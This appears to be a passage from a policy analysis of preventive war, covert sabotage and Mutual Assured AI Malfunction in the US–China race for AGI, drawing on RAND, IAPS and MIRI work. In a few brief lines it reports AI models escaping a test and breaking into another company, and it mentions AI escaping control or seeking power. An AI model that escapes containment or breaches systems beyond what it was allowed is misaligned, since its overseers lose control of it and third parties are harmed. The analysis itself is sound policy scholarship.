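Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, applied the theory of preventive war to AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks. They did this work for RAND. Their framework has four variables, which Jack Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes from the final report. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.)

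The first variable is the expected shift in the balance of power. Leaders have the most reason to attack if they expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be fast and the first state to keep its lead. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up. Speed also matters in the simple model, where peace holds if the declining state's chance of winning falls only from 0.5 to 0.45 in a year. The left side of the condition for a limited war is then 0.076.

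The second variable is how well each method of prevention would work. Force would probably work better against China, which cannot easily replace lost chips, than against the United States. But both countries can also limit the gap without force, as the United States does by restricting chip exports and Chinese companies do by copying American models. A government that expects these methods to work has less reason to use force.

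Burdette and Demelash's third variable is cost. An open attack on either country's mainland would risk nuclear war. It would also end most trade between the world's two largest economies, which would hurt the attacker even if the fighting stopped quickly. A cyber attack would do the attacker much less harm if it remained secret, but the attacker could not be sure of keeping it secret.

The fourth variable is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Conflict here includes a future in which the stronger rival never attacks but makes demands the weaker state finds intolerable. American and Chinese forces have not fought a war against each other since Korea in the early 1950s. Their governments distrust each other deeply, but either could reasonably hope to live with a stronger rival, much as American planners decided in 1964 that they could live with a nuclear-armed China.

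### Preserving a monopoly

The final RAND report, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, analyses three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's, even though the state without AGI appears to have more to fear.

However, a state trying to prevent a monopoly would have to act on a forecast of what AGI could do, while a state that had AGI would know. The owner of AGI would also be the declining state in the simple model once its rival began to catch up. If its chance of winning a war would fall from 0.9 to 0.5 and destruction were limited, the left side of the condition would be 0.36, slightly above the 0.328 for a state whose chance would fall from 0.5 to 0.1. The difference grows if AGI protects its owner from some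 of the rival's retaliation, because war then destroys less of what the owner values.

If the United States builds AGI first, as its lead in computing suggests it will, it would be the state more tempted to attack. Its leaders might think that, for a short period, they could stop China from building AGI and suffer only acceptable losses.

The closest precedent suggests that the United States would not strike first. It had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Several prominent Americans called for a preventive war, but President Truman never ordered one. The American arsenal was small in those years, and planners expected the Soviet army to overrun much of western Europe if war broke out, so the United States could not count on an easy victory. An American president with AGI might be in a stronger position, but would face a rival that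 already had nuclear weapons.

### Whether AGI could overcome nuclear deterrence

Whether the United States or China would strike first depends heavily on whether AGI could protect its owner from a nuclear attack. Fearon, who helped develop the theory of preventive war, thinks it could not. His argument appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania.

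An attacker would be safe from a nuclear rival only if it could destroy or disable nearly all the rival's weapons at once, or stop nearly every warhead launched at it. Fearon argues that neither would be reliable, because the attacker could never test the whole plan under real conditions. The defender could also use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. Even a country with a huge economic and conventional military advantage from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

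*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the think tank IAPS (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy), reaches a similar view about superintelligence. It adds that the attacker would have to neutralise the weapons before the rival realised what was happening and intervened.

Fearon's argument about the risk to a cautious attacker is persuasive. A system with a 95% chance of stopping every warhead would still leave a 5% chance of losing cities. But the threatened state might attack if it merely feared that its own deterrent would fail. In the same collection, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whatever it can really do. Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, warns that a state could feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believed that a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear forces.

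China has more reason than the United States to worry about this. It had an estimated 600 nuclear warheads in early 2025, compared with about 3,700 in the American stockpile, and American forces have practised tracking submarines for decades. But Chinese leaders know best how well their weapons are hidden. They could also respond to a growing threat by building more weapons or dispersing them, which would be much safer than attacking the United States.

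Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that even an unjustified fear of a disarming strike could make states quicker to use their weapons in a crisis that began over something else. Such a pre-emptive attack would not require a deliberate plan for preventive war, and AI would have contributed to it without being its target.

### What Chinese leaders believe

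China would launch a preventive attack only if its leaders thought AI was about to put their country at America's mercy. There is little public evidence that they think this. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 concentrated on getting AI into industry, public services and everyday products. DeepSeek says it wants to build AGI, but a company's ambition is weak evidence of what the government expects.

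A public plan may leave out what most worries the government, and China's travel controls on AI researchers show that it considers these researchers important to national security. Chinese officials could also easily have read alarming American statements. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission's 2024 recommendation for an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

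When Chinese military researchers discussed AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind system that plays the board game Go better than any human, they consistently connected DeepMind's abilities with the power of the American state (Xiao 2025, cited in Patell and Guest). If senior officials think the same way, they would see an OpenAI breakthrough as an American government breakthrough, whatever the company's actual relationship with the government. But military researchers do not decide whether China goes to war, and some may have exaggerated the threat to win funding for their own work.

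According to Patell and Guest, an adversary might hold back if it doubts that AI can give a state a decisive and lasting advantage, that the United States is on track to get one, or that the United States would use it to threaten the adversary's survival. Modest changes in these beliefs could make a large difference to the case for war. A Chinese leader who thought each claim was 50% likely, assuming the ones before it, would put the chance that all three are true at 12.5%, below the 21% at which a limited war becomes worthwhile in the simple model. At 70% each, the chance would be 34%, well above that threshold.

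Clark points out that politicians need to understand how powerful AI might become, but that convincing them could also make a preventive attack more likely. Keeping them ignorant would not be much safer, because they would then have to learn about AGI during a crisis.

### Uncertainty about the rival's progress

A government considering a preventive attack would have to judge how close its rival was to AGI. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could each conclude from the same evidence that they were ahead. Each might then expect to win a confrontation, which is another cause of war in Fearon's 1995 paper. One side might also have secretly compromised the other's computer systems, so that the victim would enter a crisis overconfident in its own forces.

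Uncertainty can also lead a state to attack a programme that does not exist. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued in 2014 that if a state can see its rival preparing to become much stronger, the threat of preventive war may be enough to stop the preparations, but that war becomes more likely when the state has to act on suspicion. Their main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which inspectors found no active nuclear weapons programme. An AI programme would be at least as hard to assess from outside, because the most important evidence would be on a company's computers.

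In the RAND and Perry World House collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives. She thinks a faster and more transparent race could make the world safer by giving states a shared understanding of the risks. Brundage argues that speed is itself dangerous because it encourages companies and governments to neglect safety and security.

Their disagreement depends largely on whether a fast race can also be transparent. Competitors usually have good reasons to hide their best work, and American developers now hide theirs from companies that copy their models. If competitors hide more as AGI gets closer, a faster race would make the ambiguous period shorter but more confusing, and Kreps's proposal would lose much of its appeal.

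IAPS thinks a transition to superintelligence lasting months or years would probably give China time to notice and respond. An unexpected breakthrough in methods could catch China unprepared, leaving it no chance to attack preventively, though IAPS considers this unlikely because progress has been fairly steady so far. China would have the most opportunity to attack if progress were fast enough to frighten it but slow enough for it to react.

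### Crisis exercises

No government has faced this decision, so researchers have asked people to act it out. RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises simulate a meeting of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. According to RAND, participants face an acute crisis along with a sign that AI is about to transform the world, and must recommend a response for the US government. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners.

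*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of RAND exercises using a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants who believed that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive American response. In another RAND scenario, Cyber Surprise, players favoured acquiring the rival's model or disrupting it. A government could attempt either covertly, with much less risk than bombing a data centre.

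The Two Moonshots result fits Burdette and Demelash's argument that belief in a lasting first-mover advantage adds to the pressure for an attack. But it does not show that this belief made players more aggressive. Generally hawkish people may be quicker both to see a decisive advantage and to recommend a forceful response. To separate these explanations, RAND would have to randomly assign players to versions of the scenario that differed only in the size of the advantage.

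Exercises can show which options people consider and what they argue about, but not how often a real government would choose an attack. Players know that nobody will die because of their advice, and they have a few hours to deal with a situation that a president's staff might study for months. Players also know from the scenario that AGI is arriving, while real officials would spend much of their time arguing about whether the intelligence was right. Repeating an exercise hundreds of times does not remove these differences. Rich Girven of RAND presents the exercises as a way to bring feedback into a policy field that is "still largely speculative".

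The exercises simulate the American side, so they offer no direct evidence of how China's leaders would decide. Americans playing Chinese officials would be a poor substitute for them.

### Mathematical models of the race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one with less attention to safety. Exactly one country builds AGI and receives the larger payoff. If the benefits of being first outweigh the perceived risks of going faster, both countries tend to accelerate, even when both would be better off slowing down together. If the perceived risks are larger, they may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable.

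Neither country in this model can attack the other, so it can't show whether a race would lead to war. It does give a possible reason why power might shift sooner than either government would like, which would leave the weaker one less time to adapt peacefully.

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models sabotage between the United States and China as a game. In the simplest version, the two countries would get the most economic growth by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other regardless of what its rival does, so both choose sabotage. Later versions add powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes competition fiercer and the outcome less stable. The effect of repeated rounds is a little surprising, because players in many such games cooperate better when they expect to meet again and can punish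 cheating. A chance to win permanently could weaken that restraint, since the loser might never be able to punish the winner.

These models derive their conclusions from assumed payoffs. They help check whether an argument is consistent, but their conclusions are only as reliable as the numbers or rankings used for those payoffs. If the model assumed that sabotage usually failed or provoked a damaging response, it could well predict restraint. In the simple model of preventive war, changing d from 0.2 to 0.9 likewise reverses the result, and nobody knows the right value for a war between the United States and China.

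### How likely is an attack?

Researchers disagree widely about how likely preventive conflict over AI is. Patell and Guest place Burdette and Demelash at the low end and Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, at the high end. They may disagree partly because they count different things. Hendrycks and colleagues include covertly degrading a training run as well as missile strikes, while RAND's low estimate is for war. Sabotage may well be likely even if war is not.

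A low yearly chance of attack can add up if the danger lasts. For example, a hypothetical 2% chance each year would amount to about 18% over ten years. A short transition to AGI might therefore carry less total risk than a long one, even if it were more dangerous in any given month.

China has the stronger motive to prevent an American monopoly, but an open attack would probably gain it little and would risk retaliation from a much larger nuclear arsenal. The United States could do more damage to China's programme, and might be more tempted to attack if it already had AGI and saw China catching up. But it can use export controls to preserve its current large lead in computing, so it has little reason to risk nuclear war.

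An open peacetime attack by either country therefore looks unlikely. The most plausible first strike in peacetime is covert sabotage, which the country responsible might deny. In a war over Taiwan, the fighting would already have brought many of the consequences that now discourage an attack, and each side could target the other's data centres for military reasons.

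## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: sabotage as a deterrent

In March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that the threat of sabotage could discourage states from racing to superintelligence. A state that tried to get superintelligence for itself could expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeded, so it would have little reason to try. They called their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War expectation that any nuclear attack would bring devastating retaliation.

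The idea of attacking data centres predates MAIM. In 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an international moratorium on the most advanced AI, with member countries willing to bomb a data centre that broke it. MAIM, by contrast, can begin without a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues claim that states are already in this situation, because large AI projects are easy to damage and a government would attack one that seemed to threaten its survival. They also recommend that states preserve this mutual vulnerability and make it less dangerous. IAPS assesses the prediction and the recommendation separately, because MAIM might be likely but unwise.

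The threatened attacks form a ladder. A state would start by spying on the rival's project, then sabotage it covertly, for example by degrading a training run. If that failed, it could attack the project openly through computer networks, and after that destroy data centres by force. At the top of the ladder it would attack targets that have nothing to do with AI. The rival could back down at any step. David Abecassis adds in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the attacker can learn from each step whether it needs a harsher one. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence.)

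To make the arrangement more stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to tell each other which AI projects they would find intolerable and how they would respond. They also recommend letting rivals inspect data centres and building them far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They advise governments against fortifying AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a serious escalation.

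### Comparison with nuclear deterrence

MAD and MAIM both rely on vulnerability. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, partly so that neither would think it could survive a nuclear war. Under MAIM, states would likewise leave their AI projects exposed to sabotage.

However, nuclear retaliation follows an attack, while sabotage under MAIM would target a development programme that has not yet harmed anyone. A nuclear power can wait if its weapons would survive a first strike, but under MAIM a state that waits too long to sabotage its rival loses. Mazarr says this inverts the logic of MAD, which kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first.

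In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, their reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept that the two differ. They describe MAIM as pre-emption, though by the definitions used here it is preventive, because the rival is not about to attack. They compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is not encouraging, since the strikes of June 2025 did not settle the conflict and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

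Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven features that make MAD work and look for them in MAIM.

| Feature | Nuclear deterrence | AI sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Clear trigger | A nuclear attack | No single event |
| Warning | Defenders can see missiles coming | Developers may hide their progress |
| Known attacker | Yes | Often uncertain |
| Ability to hit back survives | Very likely | Unclear |
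| The response succeeds | Very likely | Uncertain; the developer can rebuild or move |
| The technology stays under control | Very likely | AI may escape control |
| Both sides understand the threat | Yes | Not yet |

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not require retaliation or a known attacker. A developer that expects its project to be sabotaged has reason to hold back, even if it doesn't know who would do it. This is a good answer on those two points, but MAIM still needs a trigger, a warning, an attack that works and a rival that understands the threat.

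### Whether superintelligence would give one state decisive power

MAIM assumes that governments would see a rival's superintelligence as a threat to their survival. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the danger to come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. A state that started one might extend a lead of a few months until nobody could close it, and then use its AI scientists to develop new weapons faster than others could respond.

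Wildeford and Delaney doubt that any country would get so far ahead. When they wrote, China was only about six months behind the United States, and they thought it could very likely steal a leading model. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different times in different fields. Even a brilliant AI scientist would have to wait for experiments to confirm its discoveries and for factories to make its products.

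Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion, in which AI automates AI research, could open a gap between countries whose AI capabilities had been close. They also say that governments cannot stake their security on the hope that AI companies are wrong about automated research. They add that even allies of the state running the recursion would have reason to fear a loss of control over the AI.

The events of 2026 support both sides. Chinese companies kept collecting the answers of American models on a huge scale, which helps them stay close to their American rivals. But Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research in August, which makes full automation easier to imagine. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into another company. A government could reasonably fear losing control of AI even if it thought Mazarr was right about the balance of power.

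Leaders' beliefs matter most for MAIM. Mazarr says most reports find that Chinese experts do not expect a sudden strategic defeat and see the competition as gradual. If so, Beijing does not yet have the motive for sabotage that MAIM assumes.

### Whether rivals could see it coming

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states would struggle to observe the rival progress they were supposed to stop. They can count chips and data centres, but a developer can also advance through better algorithms, new model designs or more efficient use of data. DeepSeek developed its R1 model, released in January 2025, with much less infrastructure than leading American models needed. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

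Poor information could lead a state to attack unnecessarily or to hold back when it had reason to attack. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistakes this for a rush to build superintelligence. In another, American spies miss a powerful new model design and China takes the lead. Because missing a real breakthrough could be disastrous, a frightened government might attack on weak evidence. Its rival would know this and might attack even sooner.

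More espionage would help, but a spy who can judge a laboratory's progress can probably steal its methods too, so the victim could not easily tell monitoring from theft. Arnold also expects states to spread false information that makes their programmes look less advanced.

Abecassis points out that even developers have trouble predicting what their next model will be able to do, and that a finished model can gain new abilities when they refine it or connect it to other software. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage would make rivals accept inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a violation that it needs the inspections to detect.

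Hendrycks and Khoja reply that security at most laboratories is lax and that intelligence services would spy on them anyway. They say most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. They also argue that poor visibility makes any race dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a government that has promised to attack when it sees a certain sign is more likely to attack because of a misleading one.

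The OpenAI incident supports their view that laboratories are easy to penetrate, but developers are trying to improve security. IAPS suggests that someone who wants MAIM to work might oppose level 5 security, the level meant to stop the most capable states, because it would hide AI projects from rivals. Weaker security would also let rivals, and perhaps criminals, steal the laboratories' models. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), also from MIRI, lists as an open question whether strong security could do harm by reducing what other countries can see.

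### Whether sabotage would work more than once

Hendrycks and Khoja consider AI development easy to disrupt because it depends on large, expensive data centres and a fragile chip supply chain. According to Mazarr, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, an earlier RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), makes the same objection. The objection is strong if the aim is to stop a whole country's AI development, but an attacker worried about one laboratory's next model would have far fewer targets.

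Sabotage through computer networks would probably cause only a delay. Abecassis notes that developers watch a model's performance during training and can go back to an earlier copy if something goes wrong. Software that damages equipment would have to work on different kinds of hardware run by different companies, and operators could switch off the power before the software spread everywhere. In the crisis exercises he has seen, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects. This slowed the projects but never stopped them, even when the players used missiles. He acknowledges that the sample is limited.

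Repeated sabotage could slow a project without stopping it. Suppose each attack stops the developer's work for two months, and the saboteur then needs six more months to prepare the next one. The developer works six months out of every eight, so it progresses at three-quarters of its normal speed. An unsabotaged rival that started six months behind would catch up in two years. If each side sabotaged the other equally well, both would reach superintelligence later, but neither would gain on the other.

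*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that even this delay could not last. Algorithms and chips would keep improving while the threat of sabotage held back the largest projects. Eventually a developer could surpass the earlier frontier systems without a big data centre, so its rivals would have no obvious target.

Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold for only some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify. The Ukrainian strikes on Yandex suggest that an attacker can cause a delay but may not know when to strike again.

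### The cost of burying or dispersing data centres

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that developers could not easily protect leading data centres by building them underground, because the centres are too big and give off too much heat. They also argue that protecting AI projects against every kind of sabotage would put a developer at a serious disadvantage. They do not estimate the cost.

Epoch AI's figures allow a rough estimate of how much building underground would add to the cost of a data center. A gigawatt of computing costs about $38 billion, of which about $12 billion is for things other than servers and networking. Doubling that $12 billion would raise the total by about a third, and tripling it by nearly two-thirds. A government that believed its survival was at stake might well pay either amount.

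Time could be the bigger obstacle, since an underground data centre would presumably take longer to build than an ordinary one. A developer that waited for it could fall behind competitors that kept building above ground. Dispersing computing power across sites is cheaper, but it slows training. Wildeford and Delaney expect better methods of distributed training to reduce this slowdown.

A large underground site would also be visible during construction. A reader commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that a state could threaten to attack such a project to keep its rival vulnerable. This would give MAIM a trigger that satellites could detect, but it would mean bombing a building site because of what its owner might do there years later. Owners can also have defensive reasons to build underground, as the Emirates do after Iran's strikes.

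Better protection against hackers could make MAIM more dangerous if data centres remained exposed to missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think developers may use many AI systems to find and repair weaknesses in their software, until even a capable state could not break in. Physical attack would then be the only way to carry out the threat of sabotage. A state might fire at a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival's most advanced model was training there.

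Hendrycks and Khoja see some benefit even if a rival hardens its projects, because the rival would have less money for research and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American AI industry more resilient, which is nearly the opposite of MAIM.

### Credibility and escalation

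A threat deters only if the other side believes it. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American Nuclear Posture Review raised the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyber attack. A missile strike on an American data centre would be even riskier for China. Its leaders might choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war.

China's long-range missiles make this problem worse. According to IAPS, the United States apparently could not tell after a launch whether they carried conventional or nuclear warheads. China would have to trust American leaders not to retaliate until the missiles had landed.

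Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state seeking total dominance is the real aggressor, so its rivals would be acting in self-defence. They expect opinion to change as officials learn what superintelligence could do, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. IAPS is more cautious, observing that states already accept cyber attacks as a normal part of their rivalry but that missile strikes on civilian AI projects are far outside current norms.

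By starting with mild attacks, a state could show that its threat was serious without causing a war. But covert sabotage makes a poor warning. If engineers blame the damage on faulty hardware, their government will not know that it has crossed a line. After an obvious but anonymous attack, the government would know that somebody objected, but not whom to negotiate with. An attacker that identified itself and made a demand would lose much of the protection from retaliation that makes covert sabotage attractive.

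Hendrycks and Khoja quote another objection from Rehman and colleagues, that a state that halts its AI programme to avoid sabotage loses about as much as it would from the sabotage, so it might as well take the risk and carry on. The objection works if the rival demands a complete halt. If the rival demands only that AI systems not take over AI research, developers can comply and keep their data centres, customers and existing models. Hendrycks and Khoja would tie the threat to especially risky methods, such as handing AI research over to AI systems.

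The attacks on data centres in 2026 did not test such a threat, because no attacker appears to have wanted to stop a rival from developing superintelligence. Iran came closest to making a MAIM-style demand when it called on the Gulf states to stop supporting AI companies that helped its enemies, but the demand has not worked so far.

Russia may be the most likely to try sabotage in future. IAPS notes that Russia has less hope than China of competing in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that states in this position might even prefer war if they could no longer disrupt or steal their rivals' best models. An agreement between the United States and China would not remove that danger.

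### Agreeing on what would trigger an attack

Hendrycks and colleagues propose an intelligence recursion as one red line that would lead rivals to respond with sabotage. Their example is thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human help. Abecassis thinks this line comes very late, because a state that has such systems might soon be able to build a decisive weapon. A developer could also approach the line so gradually that no single step would justify an attack.

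Claude's growing share of Anthropic's research shows how gradually AI research could become fully automated. A rival that planned to attack before full automation would have to decide whether an AI share of 60% or 90% was too much, using figures that the company could stop publishing at any time.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a red line does not have to be precise. Nobody has shut down the American power grid with a cyber attack, although the United States has never said exactly what would provoke a nuclear response. They admit that "AGI" would be too vague a red line, but expect talks to make the limits clearer over time. IAPS gives the example of Russia, which is cautious about flying aircraft near NATO territory even though it does not know exactly when NATO would shoot one down.

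These examples show that a vague limit can deter, but they involve events that both sides can see. A blackout is obvious, and radar can track an aircraft. But a company can hand over research to AI systems inside its existing buildings, and its rivals may not know. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument therefore depends on effective inspections much more than their comparison with the power grid suggests.

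Abecassis would place the red line earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Rivals could monitor these more easily and would have more time to respond. But he accepts that such a limit would also delay useful commercial AI. The United States has most of the world's AI computing power and would be giving up its main advantage, so it would probably agree only after an event far more frightening than any so far.

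### How likely MAIM is, and whether it would help

Oscar Delaney, one of the two critics who thought mutual sabotage probably would not work, later estimated the chances in the IAPS paper. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. In that case, he thinks there is a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. If they did, there is a 60% chance that the United States would back down to avoid a world war. Multiplying the three gives:

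0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about 25%

The same numbers imply a 17% chance that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down. MAIM would then have led to the confrontation it was supposed to prevent. These numbers are one analyst's judgements, and small changes to them have a large effect on the result. Raising all three to 80% would double the chance of success to 51%.

Even if MAIM slowed AI development, it might not make the world safer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see value in the extra time for safety research, but worry that governments would build AI systems to police and outmanoeuvre their rivals, and that this could make the systems more inclined to seek power. They also point out that deterrence would work only if all important decision-makers already believed in it. They cannot say whether MAIM or an unrestrained race would carry the greater risk of nuclear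 war.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says a world under the threat of sabotage is fairly likely but would not clearly lead to lasting safety from advanced AI. Delaney says the choice depends on how bad one thinks a nuclear war would be, how much more time researchers need to make superintelligence safe, and how much worse a future dominated by one country would be than a shared one.

### A breakthrough on existing chips

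MAIM would be hardest to maintain if a laboratory improved its models without buying more chips. Suppose an American laboratory has five sites with equal computing power. Over six months, it discovers training methods that make its chips eight times as productive, and it is now close to automating its research.

Chinese satellites would detect nothing unusual. The laboratory would have no new buildings, and its sites would use about as much electricity and give off about as much heat as before. It might move some chips from serving customers to training, but companies do this routinely. Its researchers might stop publishing, though they could do that for ordinary commercial reasons. Better evidence would have to come from inside the laboratory, perhaps from an employee or internal messages.

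China would have the most time to act after the first doubling, but it would also have the least reason to, because an improvement of that size could easily look like normal progress. By the time an agent had reported all three doublings and analysts had worked out what they meant, the laboratory might already have started a recursion. If superintelligence then took another year, as Hendrycks and Khoja would consider plausible, China could still try to stop it. If it took weeks, which Abecassis thinks governments cannot rule out, China would probably have missed its chance.

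It would also have trouble finding a useful target. In the table, the chips at every site are interchangeable, and the laboratory's capacity before the breakthrough is 1.

| Sites destroyed | Chips left | Capacity with the new methods |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 8 |
| 1 | 80% | 6.4 |
| 3 | 40% | 3.2 |
| 4 | 20% | 1.6 |

Even with four of its five sites destroyed, the laboratory would have more effective computing power than it had six months earlier. China would have to destroy seven-eighths of the chips to cancel out the gain from the breakthrough, and the laboratory could still use its methods on rented machines.

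The table somewhat overstates how well the laboratory would cope. A large training run might not fit on the one remaining site, and the laboratory would need some of its chips to serve customers. It would also have fewer chips for the experiments that lead to new methods. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* treats it as an open question how much such progress depends on computing power, and whether a shortage might speed it up.

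China would probably do better to steal the new methods. The comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article describes stealing model weights as arguably a kind of maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between the two countries, and the same is true of stealing methods. Theft would be much less likely than missiles to start a war, but the American laboratory could carry on as before.

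## The law on attacking data centres and researchers

Hendrycks and Khoja describe sabotaging a rival's bid for dominance as self-defence. Whether they are right depends on the rules about when a state may use force. Once fighting has begun, the law of war governs what each side may attack. It binds the victim of aggression as strictly as the aggressor, so a state defending itself legitimately can still commit war crimes, and one that started the war illegally can still hit only lawful targets.

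### When a state may use force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against one another. The Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The United States and China can each veto a Council resolution authorising an attack on its AI programme, so the other would have to claim self-defence.

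Many governments and lawyers accept that a state may use force before it is attacked if an attack is imminent. In the classic formula, written after a British raid in 1837, the American secretary of state Daniel Webster said the need must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A looser modern version allows a state to act at its last chance to defend itself effectively, provided its rival has clearly committed itself to an attack. A government afraid of superintelligence could argue that no defence would be possible once its rival's system was finished, but training a model is not a clear commitment to attack. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that the only legal limits on a state's armaments are those the state has accepted, so merely acquiring a powerful capability is not unlawful.

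Israel claimed self-defence after it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor. In Resolution 487 the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the Charter and said Iraq was entitled to redress. The precedent is slightly weaker than the unanimous vote suggests. The American ambassador said her government voted for the resolution only because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. The Council imposed no sanctions, and it did not condemn Israel's 2007 raid on Syria.

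This silent tolerance is weak evidence of a legal right to preventive attack, although supporters can cite it. Even the United States justified its 2025 strikes on Iran to the Security Council as collective self-defence, and did not claim a right to stop a dangerous programme early. The case for attacking an AI programme would be weaker still, because Iran had promised by treaty not to build nuclear weapons and no comparable treaty restricts AI.

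The ban on threats is a further problem for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The Court said in 1996 that threatening force is unlawful whenever using it in the same circumstances would be. A government that publicly promised to bomb a rival's data centre if training passed a certain point could therefore breach the Charter before it used any force.

### When a cyber operation counts as force

The most widely used test comes from the Tallinn Manual, a study by an international group of legal experts. A cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a physical operation that would count as one. The experts agreed that Stuxnet met this test, because it broke machinery, but disagreed about whether it was serious enough to be an "armed attack", which is what allows a state to respond in self-defence. Applied to AI, the test gives roughly these answers:

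| Peacetime operation | Use of force? | Armed attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying model weights | No | No |
| Quietly spoiling a training run | Probably not, if the equipment survives | Very unlikely |
| Malware that destroys thousands of chips | Probably | Disputed |
| Missile strike on a data centre | Yes | Almost certainly |

A spoiled training run is the hardest case, because it might cost the developer hundreds of millions of dollars without damaging any chips. Some governments, including France's, say that an operation with no physical effects can be a use of force, but they have not settled how large the loss must be. An operation below that threshold may still be illegal as interference in another state's affairs. The targeted state could then respond with countermeasures, meaning non-violent acts that would otherwise be unlawful, provided it could show who was responsible. The United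 States holds that any illegal use of force justifies self-defence, so malware that destroys chips is riskier to use against it than against most countries.

A more specific UN norm dates from 2015, when a group of government experts from twenty countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed that a state should not, contrary to its legal obligations, conduct cyber activity that intentionally damages critical infrastructure. The General Assembly endorsed the group's report that year, but the norm is voluntary and does not cover missile strikes. Each state decides which of its infrastructure is critical, and Britain added data centres to its list in 2024. The norm fits a cloud site used by hospitals and banks well, but a closed training cluster less well, because it is chiefly concerned with services to the public.

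### The test for a military objective

In wartime a building is either a civilian object, which nobody may attack, or a military objective. Under Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, a military objective must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or disabling it must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The United States, Israel and Iran never joined the Protocol, but the definition binds them as customary law.

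A commercial data centre would normally qualify as a military objective, if at all, because of its current or intended future use. That use can contribute substantially to military action. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) cites reports that AI-assisted systems helped American forces find and rank about 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours, and a data centre running such a system would clearly be a military objective.

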